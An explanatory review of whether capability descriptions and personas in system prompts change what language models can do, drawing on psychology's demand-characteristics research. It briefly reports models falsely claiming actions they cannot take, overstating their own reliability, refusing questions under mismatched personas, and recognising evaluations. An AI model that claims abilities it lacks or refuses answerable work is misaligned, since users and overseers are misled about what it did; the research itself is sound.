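# Telling a language model it has a capability, and measuring whether it does

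## What does it mean to tell a language model that it has a capability?

A capability description is a passage in a language model's instructions that says the model has some ability, such as reflecting on its own reasoning, correcting its mistakes or remembering past conversations. A model given such a passage usually talks as though it were true. But a model can talk this way without having the ability, so it takes an experiment to find out whether the model can do anything it could not do before.

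### How a model comes to follow a description of itself

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which token, a word or part of a word, is likely to come next. It adds a likely token to the end and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. The calculation uses billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while people use the model.

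Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe that training in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how books, articles, code and forum threads continue. To continue a worked multiplication correctly, it needs the procedure for multiplying as well as a feel for phrasing. Post-training adjusts the weights so that, in a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", the Assistant's lines are helpful and accurate. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), the methods include further training on curated conversations and on human feedback.

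Marks and colleagues argue that the model is still predicting a character's lines after all this, and that a statement about the Assistant is evidence of what the character is like. They point to a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When the researchers told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, though this training contained no examples of German replies. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. A plainer reason assistants follow descriptions of themselves is that companies train them to follow instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from the company, developers and users, and OpenAI trains its models to follow it.

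A model can draw only on its weights and its context window. *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, defines the window as all the text the model can reference while it generates a response, including the response itself. The largest windows of current Claude models hold a million tokens. At each turn, the model receives the whole conversation so far plus the new message. Text from an earlier conversation is included only if software adds it.

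A system prompt is text placed before a conversation that tells the model who it is and how to behave. Like any other text, it takes up room in the context window. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the Claude apps start every conversation with one, which supplies recent facts and encourages certain behaviours. Outside developers can also write system prompts. An example in OpenAI's 2024 *Introducing the Model Spec* casts the model as a math tutor for a ninth-grade algebra student.

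Here are three invented system prompts. The first describes a reflective model:

> You are a reflective assistant. You notice how you arrive at your answers, you know when you are unsure, and you can describe your reasoning as it happens.

The next one describes a model that corrects itself:

> You are a self-correcting assistant. You catch your own mistakes. Before you answer, you check your work line by line and fix any errors you find.

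And this one describes a model with a memory:

> You have a persistent memory. You remember this user from earlier conversations and build on what you have learned about them.

### What can happen when the description goes in

Adding a text like these can have four results, and several of them can occur together.

Telling a model that it has a capability may change only the wording of its output. For example, a model told that it has persistent memory may greet a new user with "good to hear from you again". This is role-play compliance, in which the model talks as the description calls for, whether or not it has the ability. Psychologists have long dealt with a similar problem in people, who pick up cues about what an experimenter expects (demand characteristics) and act accordingly.

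Models claim abilities they lack even when the prompt only assigns them a role and doesn't say what they can do. Lee (2026), in *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, ran eight models through 13,600 sessions. Many of the system prompts made the model the assistant of a facility, such as a bar or a water park, without stating what it could or could not do. In the bar scenario, a patron who had been cut on the head with a bottle argued in the chat with the alleged attacker. Seven of the eight models then claimed, in at least 98 sessions out of 100, that they were taking or could take some action they had no means to take, such as calling the police. When the victim told the story alone, five of the eight almost never did so. The claims varied with the form of the conversation, even though the models could not call the police in either version. Lee recommends that deployers state the limits of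 the role, which sounds sensible, but none of the seventeen conditions tested it.

A description may also get a model to use an ability it already had but did not show by default, which researchers call elicitation. For example, a model that can find an arithmetic slip when asked to look may not look by default, and a sentence about catching mistakes might be enough to start it looking. Pangolin's German is a clear case, since the sentence about Pangolin taught the model no German. The gains can be large. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research that found them comparable to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. However, the institute uses the word more broadly and includes adding tools such as a Python interpreter, which give the model something it did not have.

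The same difficulty affects two scores in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test made of real software problems, with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. A scaffold is the program that gives a model its tasks and carries out its commands. The model's weights were the same in both cases, but the best scaffolds typically also allow more computation or give the model more ways to act, so only part of the gap is elicitation in the narrow sense.

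Other gains come from the description's text but not from its claim. In the self-correcting prompt, the first two sentences describe the model, but the last is a work instruction phrased as a description. If the model goes through its work line by line and finds more errors, the instruction may be the cause, and the words "you are a self-correcting assistant" may have had no effect. A description may also help just by making the model write more, because a model computes each token from the text before it and can build on a calculation it has written out. OpenAI once explicitly advised its models to show their work before answering hard calculation problems. It reports that current models learn the habit in training, which suggests that a prompt with that advice hidden in it has less to add. To separate the effect of the claim from the effects of the rest of the text, an experimenter needs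 a placebo prompt that matches the original in length and form but omits the claim.

This is hard to distinguish from elicitation, because telling a model to check its work is one way to draw out an ability it already has. It still matters which sentence in the prompt drew out the ability, because someone who credits the sentence that flatters the model will keep it and remove the instruction that helped.

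Finally, the text may be accompanied by software that provides the capability it describes. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on a memory feature for Claude that keeps a record users can view, edit and download. Software puts parts of that record back into the context window. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 can track how much of their context window is left because the company's software inserts the current count after each tool call. Without that count, a prompt that said "you always know how much space you have left" would only encourage the model to make up a figure.

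Training can also be what adds the capability. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared training a model with telling it to put its system prompt above conflicting instructions from users or tools. One version of the model was only given this ranking in its system prompt, and another was trained on examples of it. Training made the model far more robust, and in some cases training plus the written ranking worked best.

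Only an addition of this kind gives a model an ability it lacked. A system prompt is input and leaves the weights unchanged, so it can steer the model among the things those weights already allow and pass on whatever information it contains. A prompt that lists a user's past orders lets the model answer questions about them, and the list is the addition that makes this possible. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes memory in the weights, in the context and in external stores, and the sentence "you remember this user" puts no facts about the user into any of them. Scores can still rise without any new ability, because models often perform below what they can do, and both elicitation and hidden instructions recover some of the missing performance.

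### Capability, performance and self-report

Capability is what a model can do, performance is what it does on a particular occasion, and self-report is what it writes when someone asks about itself. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition of capability: a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A failed test therefore does not prove that the ability is missing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question. The format of a prompt or a limit on answer length can likewise make a language model fail at a task it is capable of doing. The book names two opposite errors that follow from ignoring the difference between capability and performance: reading human-like tendencies into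 a model's output too easily, and dismissing an ability because the model does not show it in a recognisably human way.

An invented example shows how performance, self-report and capability can differ. A shop uses a model to total its invoices. The system prompt contains the self-correcting description and a rule that the model must reply with the total alone. The model gets 62 of 100 invoices right. When a tester removes the rule and lets the model write out the additions, it gets 97 right. She asks how reliable its totals are, and it replies that it catches all its mistakes, which would mean a score of 100. So its performance in the shop is 62, its self-report is 100, and the best available estimate of its capability is 97. She then restores the rule and deletes the description. The model again gets 62 right, but when she asks about reliability, it now replies that it may make errors.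 The description changed the model's self-report but not its performance.

Some researchers would object to the idea of a capability that underlies the scores. *CreditAudit* (2026) treats capability as always dependent on the interaction setting, including the system prompt, so one model has as many capabilities as there are settings. On that view, any prompt that raises a score has raised a capability. This is a reasonable way to choose a model for a product, where the setting is part of the product, but finding out what the prompt contributed still requires a comparison with a different prompt. The term "capability gain" is most useful when it means better performance on tasks that need the ability, beyond what a suitable control prompt gives. The rest of the set-up also has to stay constant. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) notes that a model's skill at answering from documents cannot be separated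 from the documents a search system supplies, so it keeps the search fixed when comparing models.

Self-report is the easiest of the three to collect and the weakest evidence. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve model set-ups to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, then compared the predictions with the measured behaviour. When the models saw only a description of the situation, the correlation averaged +0.04. It rose to +0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" instead worked as well, at +0.28. The evaluation most relevant here measured how well the models did in different subjects. Direct self-report correlated with the results at +0.06, while the average score of the other models, which can be found without asking the model anything, correlated at +0.83. The results depended mostly on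 which subjects are hard for models generally, so this evaluation is a weak test of privileged self-knowledge, but it does show that a model's answer is a poor guide to where it will succeed.

### Who makes such claims, and what the record of gains looks like

Product makers have good reason to describe abilities in system prompts, since a model needs information about the tools it has. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, collected 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed. A rough automatic sorting assigned 58% of the words to tools and protocols, 7.4% to memory and context, and 2.9% to identity or persona. The collection shows which abilities vendors describe, but Patsakis and colleagues note that it does not confirm that the products have them. Copying a leaked passage about memory into another prompt does not give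 the model a memory store.

Users come to believe these claims partly because the model's own replies support them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One user asked a chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, pasted the result into many conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot replied that the text had caused "emergent behavior". Others devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot's memory from one session to the next. Moore and colleagues do not present these extreme cases as typical. Much milder influences can also shift people's judgement. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) used videos that presented language models as machines, tools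 or companions, and found that the companion framing affected which mental capacities people attributed to them.

False beliefs about a model's capabilities usually do more mundane harm. A customer who believes the model has a memory stops repeating the allergy he mentioned last week, or a firm that believes its model checks its own sums stops having a person check them. Regulators can make a similar mistake. *Prompt Governance* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) warns of a "compliance illusion", in which a system prompt appears to satisfy a rule but the system does not reliably behave accordingly.

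Their warning rests on a survey of 287 papers about system prompts and similar standing instructions. Many of the papers report that a well-designed prompt improved accuracy on particular tasks. Others report no measurable effect, or better results from further training, and some found that assigning a persona made performance worse. Some favour long, specific prompts and others short ones. Neumann and colleagues sorted claims into supportive and critical ones but did not pool effect sizes, so their survey cannot give an average gain. Some of the disagreement probably arises because "a system prompt" can mean a bare description in one study and a page of working instructions in another.

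Even instructions on how to do a task do not help every model. *One Battle After Another* (2025) tested how well models follow instructions over many turns, with and without a system prompt that set out the task's requirements. Gemini 3 Pro's performance fell the most without the prompt, while Llama 4's improved. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that some persona prompts lowered a reliability score by up to 8.2%, and that a prompt explicitly encouraging models to follow instructions better did not improve it.

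## What has psychology learned about subjects who act as the experimenter expects?

People in psychology experiments usually try to work out what the experiment is about, and their guesses can change how they behave. Since the late 1950s, psychologists have developed ways to estimate how much of a result could come from such guesses. Most of these methods can be adapted to a language model whose prompt says it is reflective or has a memory, although the comparison between people and models doesn't always hold.

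### The good subject

Martin Orne, a psychiatrist and psychologist, came to the problem through hypnosis. He wanted to know whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter does, so he needed a task that unhypnotized people would refuse or soon abandon. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) reports that he could not find one.

In one attempt, the experimenter gave each subject about 2,000 sheets of random digits and asked for the sum of every adjacent pair, or 224 additions a sheet. He took away the subject's watch, said he would return eventually, and gave up after five and a half hours. He designed the next version to be plainly pointless. After each sheet, subjects had to pick up a card with further instructions, which were always to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. They also kept this up for several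 hours, with little sign of hostility. When asked afterwards, they described it as an endurance test or something similar.

These were informal pilot studies with three or four subjects in each group, so they don't show how common such obedience is. But they led Orne to an explanation. Volunteers usually hope the study will contribute to science and want to be a "good subject", so they try to discover the hypothesis and behave in a way that supports it. Orne called the cues that reveal the hypothesis the demand characteristics of the experiment. They include campus rumours, the wording of the advertisement, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. If students take a test before and after a treatment, for example, any of them can see that the experimenter expects a change.

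Orne believed that most subjects responded to the cues without being fully aware of it, rather than faking. He thought cues worked best when they conveyed the experiment's purpose without making it obvious. A subject who sees exactly what the experimenter wants may overcorrect in an effort to be honest.

He also tested what the cues could do by themselves. Researchers were then reporting hallucinations and other striking effects from sensory deprivation, in which people spend hours or days cut off from most sights and sounds. Orne and his colleague Karl Scheibe kept the trappings of these studies but left out the deprivation. Their subjects signed release forms and then spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water, a sandwich and a red "panic button". Ten control subjects, whom the experimenters told they were controls, spent the same time in the room without the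 button. The groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures, although only six differences were significant even at a lenient 10% level. The study doesn't establish what real deprivation does, but it shows that release forms and a panic button can produce some of the same effects. A capability description with no software behind it likewise supplies the cues without the thing they refer to.

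### Three quasi-controls

An ordinary control group goes through the same procedure as the experimental group, without the treatment. Orne (1969), in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, proposed three further comparisons in which people actively help the experimenter find out what cues about the expected result could produce. He called them quasi-controls because they test the experiment's design and cannot measure the treatment's effect.

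The simplest check is to ask subjects afterwards what they thought the study was about. The interviewer starts with an open question, encourages a guess from anyone who answers "I don't know", and only later asks about specific hypotheses. Ideally, the interviewer doesn't know how the subject behaved. Orne warned of a "pact of ignorance": a subject who admits to having seen through the study may have wasted his time, and the experimenter would have to replace him, so neither has much reason to probe. Subjects may also infer the hypothesis from their own behaviour. Someone who falls asleep after taking a capsule will correctly conclude that it was a sleeping pill, but that conclusion did not put him to sleep.

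The second method, which Orne called the non-experiment, avoids this problem because the participants never receive the treatment. The experimenter recruits people from the same population as the real subjects, shows them the room and the equipment, and reads them the instructions. These participants then complete the tests as if they had been through the procedure. When Orne's group did this for sensory deprivation, the participants' data closely resembled those of the published studies.

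Some hypnosis research used simulators, people who could not be hypnotised and whom one experimenter asked to act hypnotised in front of a second. They got no training in how hypnotised people behave, so they had to work it out from the same cues the real subjects had. They knew that the second experimenter could not tell who was pretending. He saw real and simulating subjects in random order, which made him more likely to treat them alike. The simulators could fool even well-trained hypnotists.

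If simulators and hypnotised subjects behave the same way, the cues were enough to produce the behaviour, so the experiment gives no reason to credit hypnosis. But this does not show that the hypnotised subjects were also responding to the cues. Orne's example is sodium amytal, a strong sedative. People who have taken it will do badly on a test of concentration because of the drug, but people pretending to have taken it will do badly too.

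If the groups behave differently, the cues alone are a less plausible explanation, because the simulators were trying to use them and still behaved differently from the other subjects. This makes an effect of hypnosis more likely but doesn't prove it. The request to pretend might also account for the difference, because it gives simulators a different task and can make them evasive or suspicious.

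Orne's group ran into this problem when they studied what happens if a hypnotist suddenly disappears. While a subject was under hypnosis, a tape recorder stopped, a desk lamp went out, and the experimenter muttered about a fuse and hurried from the room. Five of the six hypnotised subjects took some time to come out of hypnosis, while five of the six simulators kept pretending for the full half hour until he returned. The difference was statistically significant, but Orne did not accept it as evidence about hypnosis, because the simulators said in interviews that they had recognised the power failure as staged. The overhead lights had stayed on, there was an obvious one-way mirror, and a recording machine had kept running. The hypnotised subjects might have noticed the same clues.

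The researchers repeated the experiment with a more convincing power failure and a hidden way to observe the room. This time five of the six simulators stopped pretending as soon as the experimenter left, which showed that they believed they were alone. The hypnotised subjects again came out of hypnosis slowly, and the researchers could now accept their behaviour as genuine. The groups were tiny, but the simulators had exposed a flaw in the first experiment that a significance test could not reveal.

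### Can expectation raise a test score?

Orne thought that demand characteristics mattered less in studies of people's best performance. This makes sense, because people can't solve a hard problem just by wanting to please an experimenter. But people don't always perform at their best, and expecting to do well might make them try harder. Research on "brain training", which uses mental exercises meant to improve general abilities, has tested this directly.

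Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues recruited 50 people in 2016 with two flyers. One advertised "brain training & cognitive enhancement", and the other mentioned only the research credits that students could earn, according to George Mason University's *Positive Results From Brain Training Programs May Stem From Placebo Effects*. Participants took two tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, then trained for an hour and took two more tests the next day. In the training task, people follow two streams of items and respond when one repeats an item from a set number of steps earlier (Jarrett, 2016, *Are the benefits of brain training no more than a placebo effect?*). Those who answered the suggestive flyer improved by the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points, according to the abstract reprinted in Bownds (2016), *Placebo effects in brain training*, while the others did not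 improve. An hour is too short for such training to work, so Foroughi's team attributed the gain to expectation.

The weak point is that people chose which flyer to answer. Those who answered the suggestive flyer believed more strongly that intelligence can change, and may have differed in other ways before the study began. In *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects*, Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2021) copied the recruitment method but matched the groups on this belief, and neither group improved. In a further study, they recruited everyone with a suggestive poster and compared 25 people who held the belief strongly with 25 who did not. Again, neither group showed a significant gain in fluid intelligence. Studies this small could easily miss a modest effect, but they give little support to one as large as 5 to 10 points.

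Parong, Seitz and colleagues (2022), in *Expectation effects in working memory training*, tried harder to change what people expected. They assigned participants to either memory training or a trivia game. Within each group, they raised some people's expectations and lowered others', both by telling them what to expect and by giving them experiences designed to confirm it. Across ten tests taken afterwards, people with raised expectations did better than those with lowered expectations, whichever activity they had done. The evidence is thin, since the result was barely significant (p = 0.044) on a one-sided test. On a later set of tests, after the researchers had revealed the study's purpose, the benefit of training was still significant but the benefit of expectation was not.

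Other studies have changed people's view of their performance without changing the performance itself. In *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement*, Winkler and Hermann (2019) gave 50 adults a nasal spray of sesame oil with a trace of chilli extract. They told half that it was a stimulant and half that it was an allergy drug that would dull their alertness. Another 25 people got no spray. Everyone took tests of attention and working memory before and after. The "stimulant" group rated its change in performance 1.16 standard deviations more favourably than the "allergy drug" group did, and felt less tired, but its scores changed no differently from those of the other groups. Winkler and Hermann also describe an earlier experiment in which people heard a tone that would supposedly help or harm their thinking. The tone strongly affected how well they thought they did, but had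 no effect on their scores.

Expecting a benefit does not reliably improve attention either. A 2019 study by Tiraboschi and colleagues found that people did better on a visual attention task if they had read that playing a game would help them, even though the game was only Sudoku. A larger replication in 2025 by Joessel and colleagues found no such effect. Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *No Effect of Expectancy on Visuospatial Attention*, used a virtual-reality shooting game, which people might more readily believe improves attention. Among the 77 participants who took the attention test both before and after playing, a short video raised expectations but not scores. Another 63 took only the later test, in case the first one affected the result. Their scores did not differ by video either, but the video had not raised their expectations.

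Winkler and Hermann mention one exception, a knowledge test on which students did better when they believed the answers had flashed up too quickly to see. No answers had appeared, so the students must have made better use of what they already knew. In a language model, that would count as elicitation. Together, these experiments show that expectations change what people report about themselves far more reliably than they change what people can do.

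However, even a small effect on scores can spoil a comparison. Many training studies use an active control group, which spends the same amount of time on another activity. Boot and colleagues (2013) explain why this may not be enough in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology*. Suppose one group plays a fast action game and another a slow puzzle game. If only the action players expect sharper attention, a difference in scores could come from the game, the expectation or both. The control group accounts for expectation only if its members expect to improve as much as the others do.

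A matching placebo is hard to design. Two pills can look identical, but Parong and colleagues point out that a training task with the active ingredient will necessarily look and feel different from one without it. Prompts have the same problem. If the control is dull filler and the tested prompt sounds very promising, the two differ in more than the method under test, so a good placebo prompt has to sound just as promising.

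Expectation can also interact with a real effect. Orne describes a trial of the tranquilliser meprobamate in which the drug did better than a placebo only when the doctors were enthusiastic about it. Similarly, a capability description might help only alongside a working method. If so, testing the description alone would miss its effect.

### How large are demand effects?

Orne's idea became standard in psychology before anyone had tested it thoroughly. McCambridge, de Bruin and Witton (2012), in *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, searched for studies designed to measure demand effects on behaviour outside the laboratory. They found only seven, most of them weak, and their definitions of the term differed.

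Researchers can measure this effect by deliberately strengthening it. Economists Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth set out this method in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018). They told some participants that the researchers expected them to do more of something than they normally would, and told others that the researchers expected less. If the unspoken cues in an ordinary experiment are no stronger than these statements, and people do not deliberately defy them, then behaviour unaffected by the researchers' expectations should lie between the two groups' results. A narrow gap between the groups means that those expectations cannot explain much of the behaviour seen in the ordinary experiment.

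*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) summarises the economists' findings. Statements of this kind had modest effects, of around 0.13 standard deviations, and the effect was not statistically significant in nine of eleven games. Telling people they would be doing the researchers a favour had a more consistent effect, of 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations.

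Woodley and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,252 experienced online participants. In the first, people divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger. One group read that the researchers expected more generosity than usual, a second read the opposite, and a third read neither. Later, 57% of the first group said the hypothesis was that people would give large amounts, compared with 7% of the second and 14% of the third. The three groups gave away almost the same amount, averaging 35, 31 and 32 cents. In the other experiments, on a moral dilemma and on political attitudes, what participants read also changed their beliefs about the hypothesis but not their answers. Pooling the results, Woodley and colleagues conclude that demand effects in studies like these are unlikely to exceed 0.2 standard deviations.

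That is good evidence about openly stating what the experimenter expects to anonymous people who have little reason to help. It is weaker evidence about the subtle cues that Orne considered the most powerful, or about tasks on which people have no settled preferences. Woodley and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and they cite a meta-analysis of mostly in-person studies that found a small effect of 0.21 standard deviations. So the danger is real but, at least for people, probably smaller than textbooks suggest.

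A different objection is that a response to demand can be truthful. Olivier Corneille and Peter Lush, in *Sixty Years After Orne's American Psychologist Article* (2023), distinguish whether participants are aware of the hypothesis, whether they want to go along with it, and how they do so. Some may say what the experimenter wants to hear, while others may bring about the expected experience in themselves. In the rubber hand illusion, for example, people watch someone stroke a fake hand while their own hidden hand is stroked in time with it, and many report that the fake hand feels like theirs. Corneille and Lush argue that cues about what the experimenter expects can produce this feeling, in which case the report is sincere.

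Orne had already seen demand affect a bodily reaction that is hard to fake. In a lie-detection experiment, he and Lawrence Gustafson told some students that only psychopaths and habitual liars could beat the machine, so these students had a reason to want to be caught. They told others that intelligent and mature people could beat it. After a first round, they told each student, at random, that the machine had or had not caught the lie. Students who got the result they were hoping for showed weaker skin responses to their next lie, whether they had hoped to be caught or to beat the machine.

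This makes self-reports harder to interpret, since a cue may cause an experience as well as a claim to have one. It matters much less for abilities, because whether an answer is correct does not depend on the person's sincerity.

### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

Orne's subjects cared about science and wanted to be useful. A language model trained to follow instructions can also act as the experimenter expects without either motive, since a description in a system prompt is close to an instruction. Orne distinguished acting on the experimenter's expectations from following instructions. He wrote that subjects will do what the experimenter tells them to do, and that demonstrating this "would prove little". By that standard, much of what a model does after reading "you are a reflective assistant" is obedience, so the small effects Woodley and colleagues found in people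 can't be used to estimate the size of the effects in models.

Models are easier to study in other respects. A tester can start every trial from the same weights and the same text, so nothing carries over from earlier trials. Gonçalves and colleagues needed two extra groups of people to find out whether the first attention test had affected the second. With a model, the tester can give the second test in a new conversation. She can also run the same model in every condition, which avoids the flaw in Foroughi's study, where different kinds of people may have answered the two flyers.

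Models pick up on cues that they are in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if one test and one real conversation were picked at random, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Chance is 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The models were also much better than chance at identifying what a test was for, which is closer to what Orne meant by perceiving the hypothesis. But the researchers asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the question otherwise, and may not act differently if it does.

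### Running the quasi-controls on a model

A tester can easily end a conversation by asking the model what the exchange was meant to find out. She can also copy the conversation at any earlier point and ask there, leaving the original to continue undisturbed. Orne had to recruit a new group for every stopping point, because his questions would have alerted anyone who went on. If the model also gives more "reflective" answers in runs where it can name the hypothesis, the cues become a plausible cause. However, the model may have worked out the purpose only when asked, so the tester needs to follow up by changing the prompt.

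In a non-experiment, the tester presents the system prompt and the tasks as documents about some other model and asks for the answers that model would give. If these answers sound as reflective as the real ones, the reflective style could be a guess at what the prompt calls for. However, a model that reads about a system prompt has the whole prompt in its context window, so any useful instructions may help it even though the text is supposedly about another model. Orne did not face this problem, because a person who hears about a pill has not swallowed it. The method therefore works best when the thing under test is more than text, such as a memory store or additional training.

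Simulators are well suited to testing a memory feature. In an invented example, a company gives its model a store of notes from past conversations. The tester mentions 40 arbitrary facts in early sessions, such as the name of a user's boat. Later she runs one copy with the store and a second, the simulator, without it, and tells the simulator to pretend it remembers the user. A grader who doesn't know which is which finds both equally warm and familiar, but the copy with the store gets 37 of the 40 facts right and the simulator gets two. The correct facts are good evidence of memory and the familiar tone is not, because a model can produce the tone by acting but can't learn the name of a boat that way. The tester can then run a third copy without the store, told only "you remember this user". If it also gets about two facts right, the sentence has given it no memory.

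The method is less decisive for self-correction. A model that pretends to check a sum may write out the calculation and find the mistake, whereas pretending to be hypnotised does not make a person hypnotised. If the simulator corrects as many errors as the model with the self-correcting prompt, the request to pretend may have elicited the same ability. That result would still undermine the claim that the prompt's particular wording was responsible.

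Testers can bound the effect of stated expectations by adding a sentence to the prompt. In one version, the sentence says that they expect the prompt to improve accuracy, and in another, that they expect it to reduce accuracy. The first version is more informative, because a model can raise its score only if it has some unused ability, but can lower it by giving wrong answers to questions it could have got right. If the optimistic sentence raises the score by one point and the full capability description raises it by ten, a stated expectation of that strength is unlikely to account for the gain.

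## Does giving a model a persona change what it can do?

A persona is a role that a prompt assigns to a model, such as a physics expert or a small child. "You are a world-class physicist" implies many abilities, whereas "you catch your own mistakes" names one. Personas reliably change the voice and format of a model's answers and what it writes about itself. They rarely make its answers more accurate, and some lower its scores.

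### Early reports of large gains

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, gave the model behind ChatGPT roles suited to twelve sets of reasoning problems. It played an excellent math teacher for arithmetic, and a coin that always knows which side is up for a puzzle about flipped coins. Accuracy rose on ten of the twelve sets. It went from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on Last Letter, which asks the model to join the last letters of several words.

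Elicitation explains the Last Letter result better than a new ability does. Given the words "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian" and no role, the model replied "saznln". When told to act as a teacher explaining the task to a student, it went through the words one by one and arrived at "sann". Kong and colleagues concluded that the role acted as an indirect request to reason step by step. The direct request, "Let's think step by step", raised the Last Letter score to 53.2% and did better than the role on the coin puzzle, by 98.8% to 89.4%. The role prompts also described the task and included a reply, picked by the researchers from several samples, in which the model accepted its part.

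Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested much plainer prompts. They tried 162 roles, from lawyer to mother, on 2,410 factual questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. A revised version of the paper covers nine models, some of them from 2024. No role did significantly better than a prompt without one, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than other roles. Prompts like "you are talking to a lawyer" did slightly better than prompts like "you are a lawyer", which counts against the idea that telling the model it has expertise is what helps.

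Accuracy did rise significantly when Zheng and colleagues counted only the best role for each question. However, counting this way gives the model up to 162 attempts at every question, so its score would rise even if the roles only changed its answers at random. To benefit, a user would have to know in advance which role to choose. The automatic methods the researchers tried for choosing a role often did no better than choosing at random.

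### Experts, children and toddlers on hard questions

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, December 2025) gave harder questions to six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with doctorates in the relevant field score 65%. It also used 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question, so guesses are rarely right. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt to reduce the effect of random variation in its answers.

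Eight prompts told the model it was "a world-class expert" in a field such as physics, law or history. Three others gave it the role of someone who knows little: a layperson with no training in the subject, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. The baseline had no persona, but the standard GPQA system prompt already calls the model "a very intelligent assistant". The experiment therefore shows what an expert role adds to a prompt that already calls the model intelligent.

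On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably improved any model. The only significant gain came from the young child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points. Nobody has a good explanation for this gain, and a study with so many comparisons will produce some odd results by chance. All three low-knowledge personas lowered o4-mini's score, and the toddler persona also lowered GPT-4o's.

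On MMLU-Pro, Basil and colleagues found no significant gain from expert personas in five of the six models, and nine significant losses. Five expert personas did improve Gemini 2.0 Flash's score, the engineering expert by 8.9 points. The model answered the same mixture of engineering, law and chemistry questions under every persona, so the field of expertise probably didn't cause the gains. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such gain.

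Basil and colleagues also sorted the GPQA questions by subject to see whether a physics-expert persona did better on physics questions. It did not, and neither did personas from related fields. When given an expert persona from an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

### Do some models gain from a persona?

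An average across models could hide gains for some and losses for others. Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cognitive Enhancement* that stronger models gained more from a persona. They tested four sizes of Qwen3 on MMLU, first with the bare question and then with an instruction to answer as an expert in the subject. The smallest model's accuracy barely changed, from 75.6% to 75.4%. The largest, with 32 billion weights, rose from 84.1% to 85.6%, and gained 1.8 points on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test. But it did worse with the persona in 14 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

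The language of the persona instruction mattered about as much as whether there was one. On MMLU-Redux, the largest Qwen3 scored 85.8% with the persona in Japanese and 83.4% with it in Chinese, the same as its score without a persona. A weaker model, Llama3-8B, fell from 53.9% to 24.9% when the persona was in Khmer.

Zhuang and colleagues suggest that a persona helps only if the model correctly understands the role and its field. That fits the difference between large and small models, but it does not easily explain why Qwen3, which learned from huge amounts of Chinese text, should understand an expert better in Japanese. They also gave the smallest model longer descriptions of the expert in seven subjects where the short one had lowered its scores. The losses mostly shrank, and in two subjects they became small gains. But scores picked for being unusually bad tend to improve on a second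 try anyway, so this result only weakly supports their explanation.

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They gave 20 models expert roles on seven tests and compared the results with two baselines, which were the bare question and the question plus "Let's think step by step". The role prompts beat the better baseline in about two-thirds of cases.

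That is less impressive than it sounds. For each of the 15 open-weight models, Khan and colleagues tried two roles in three positions and kept the best result on each test, so there were six role prompts against two baselines. If all eight prompts were equally good, a role prompt would come first three times in four by chance. The researchers ran no significance tests and did not include models trained to reason at length before answering.

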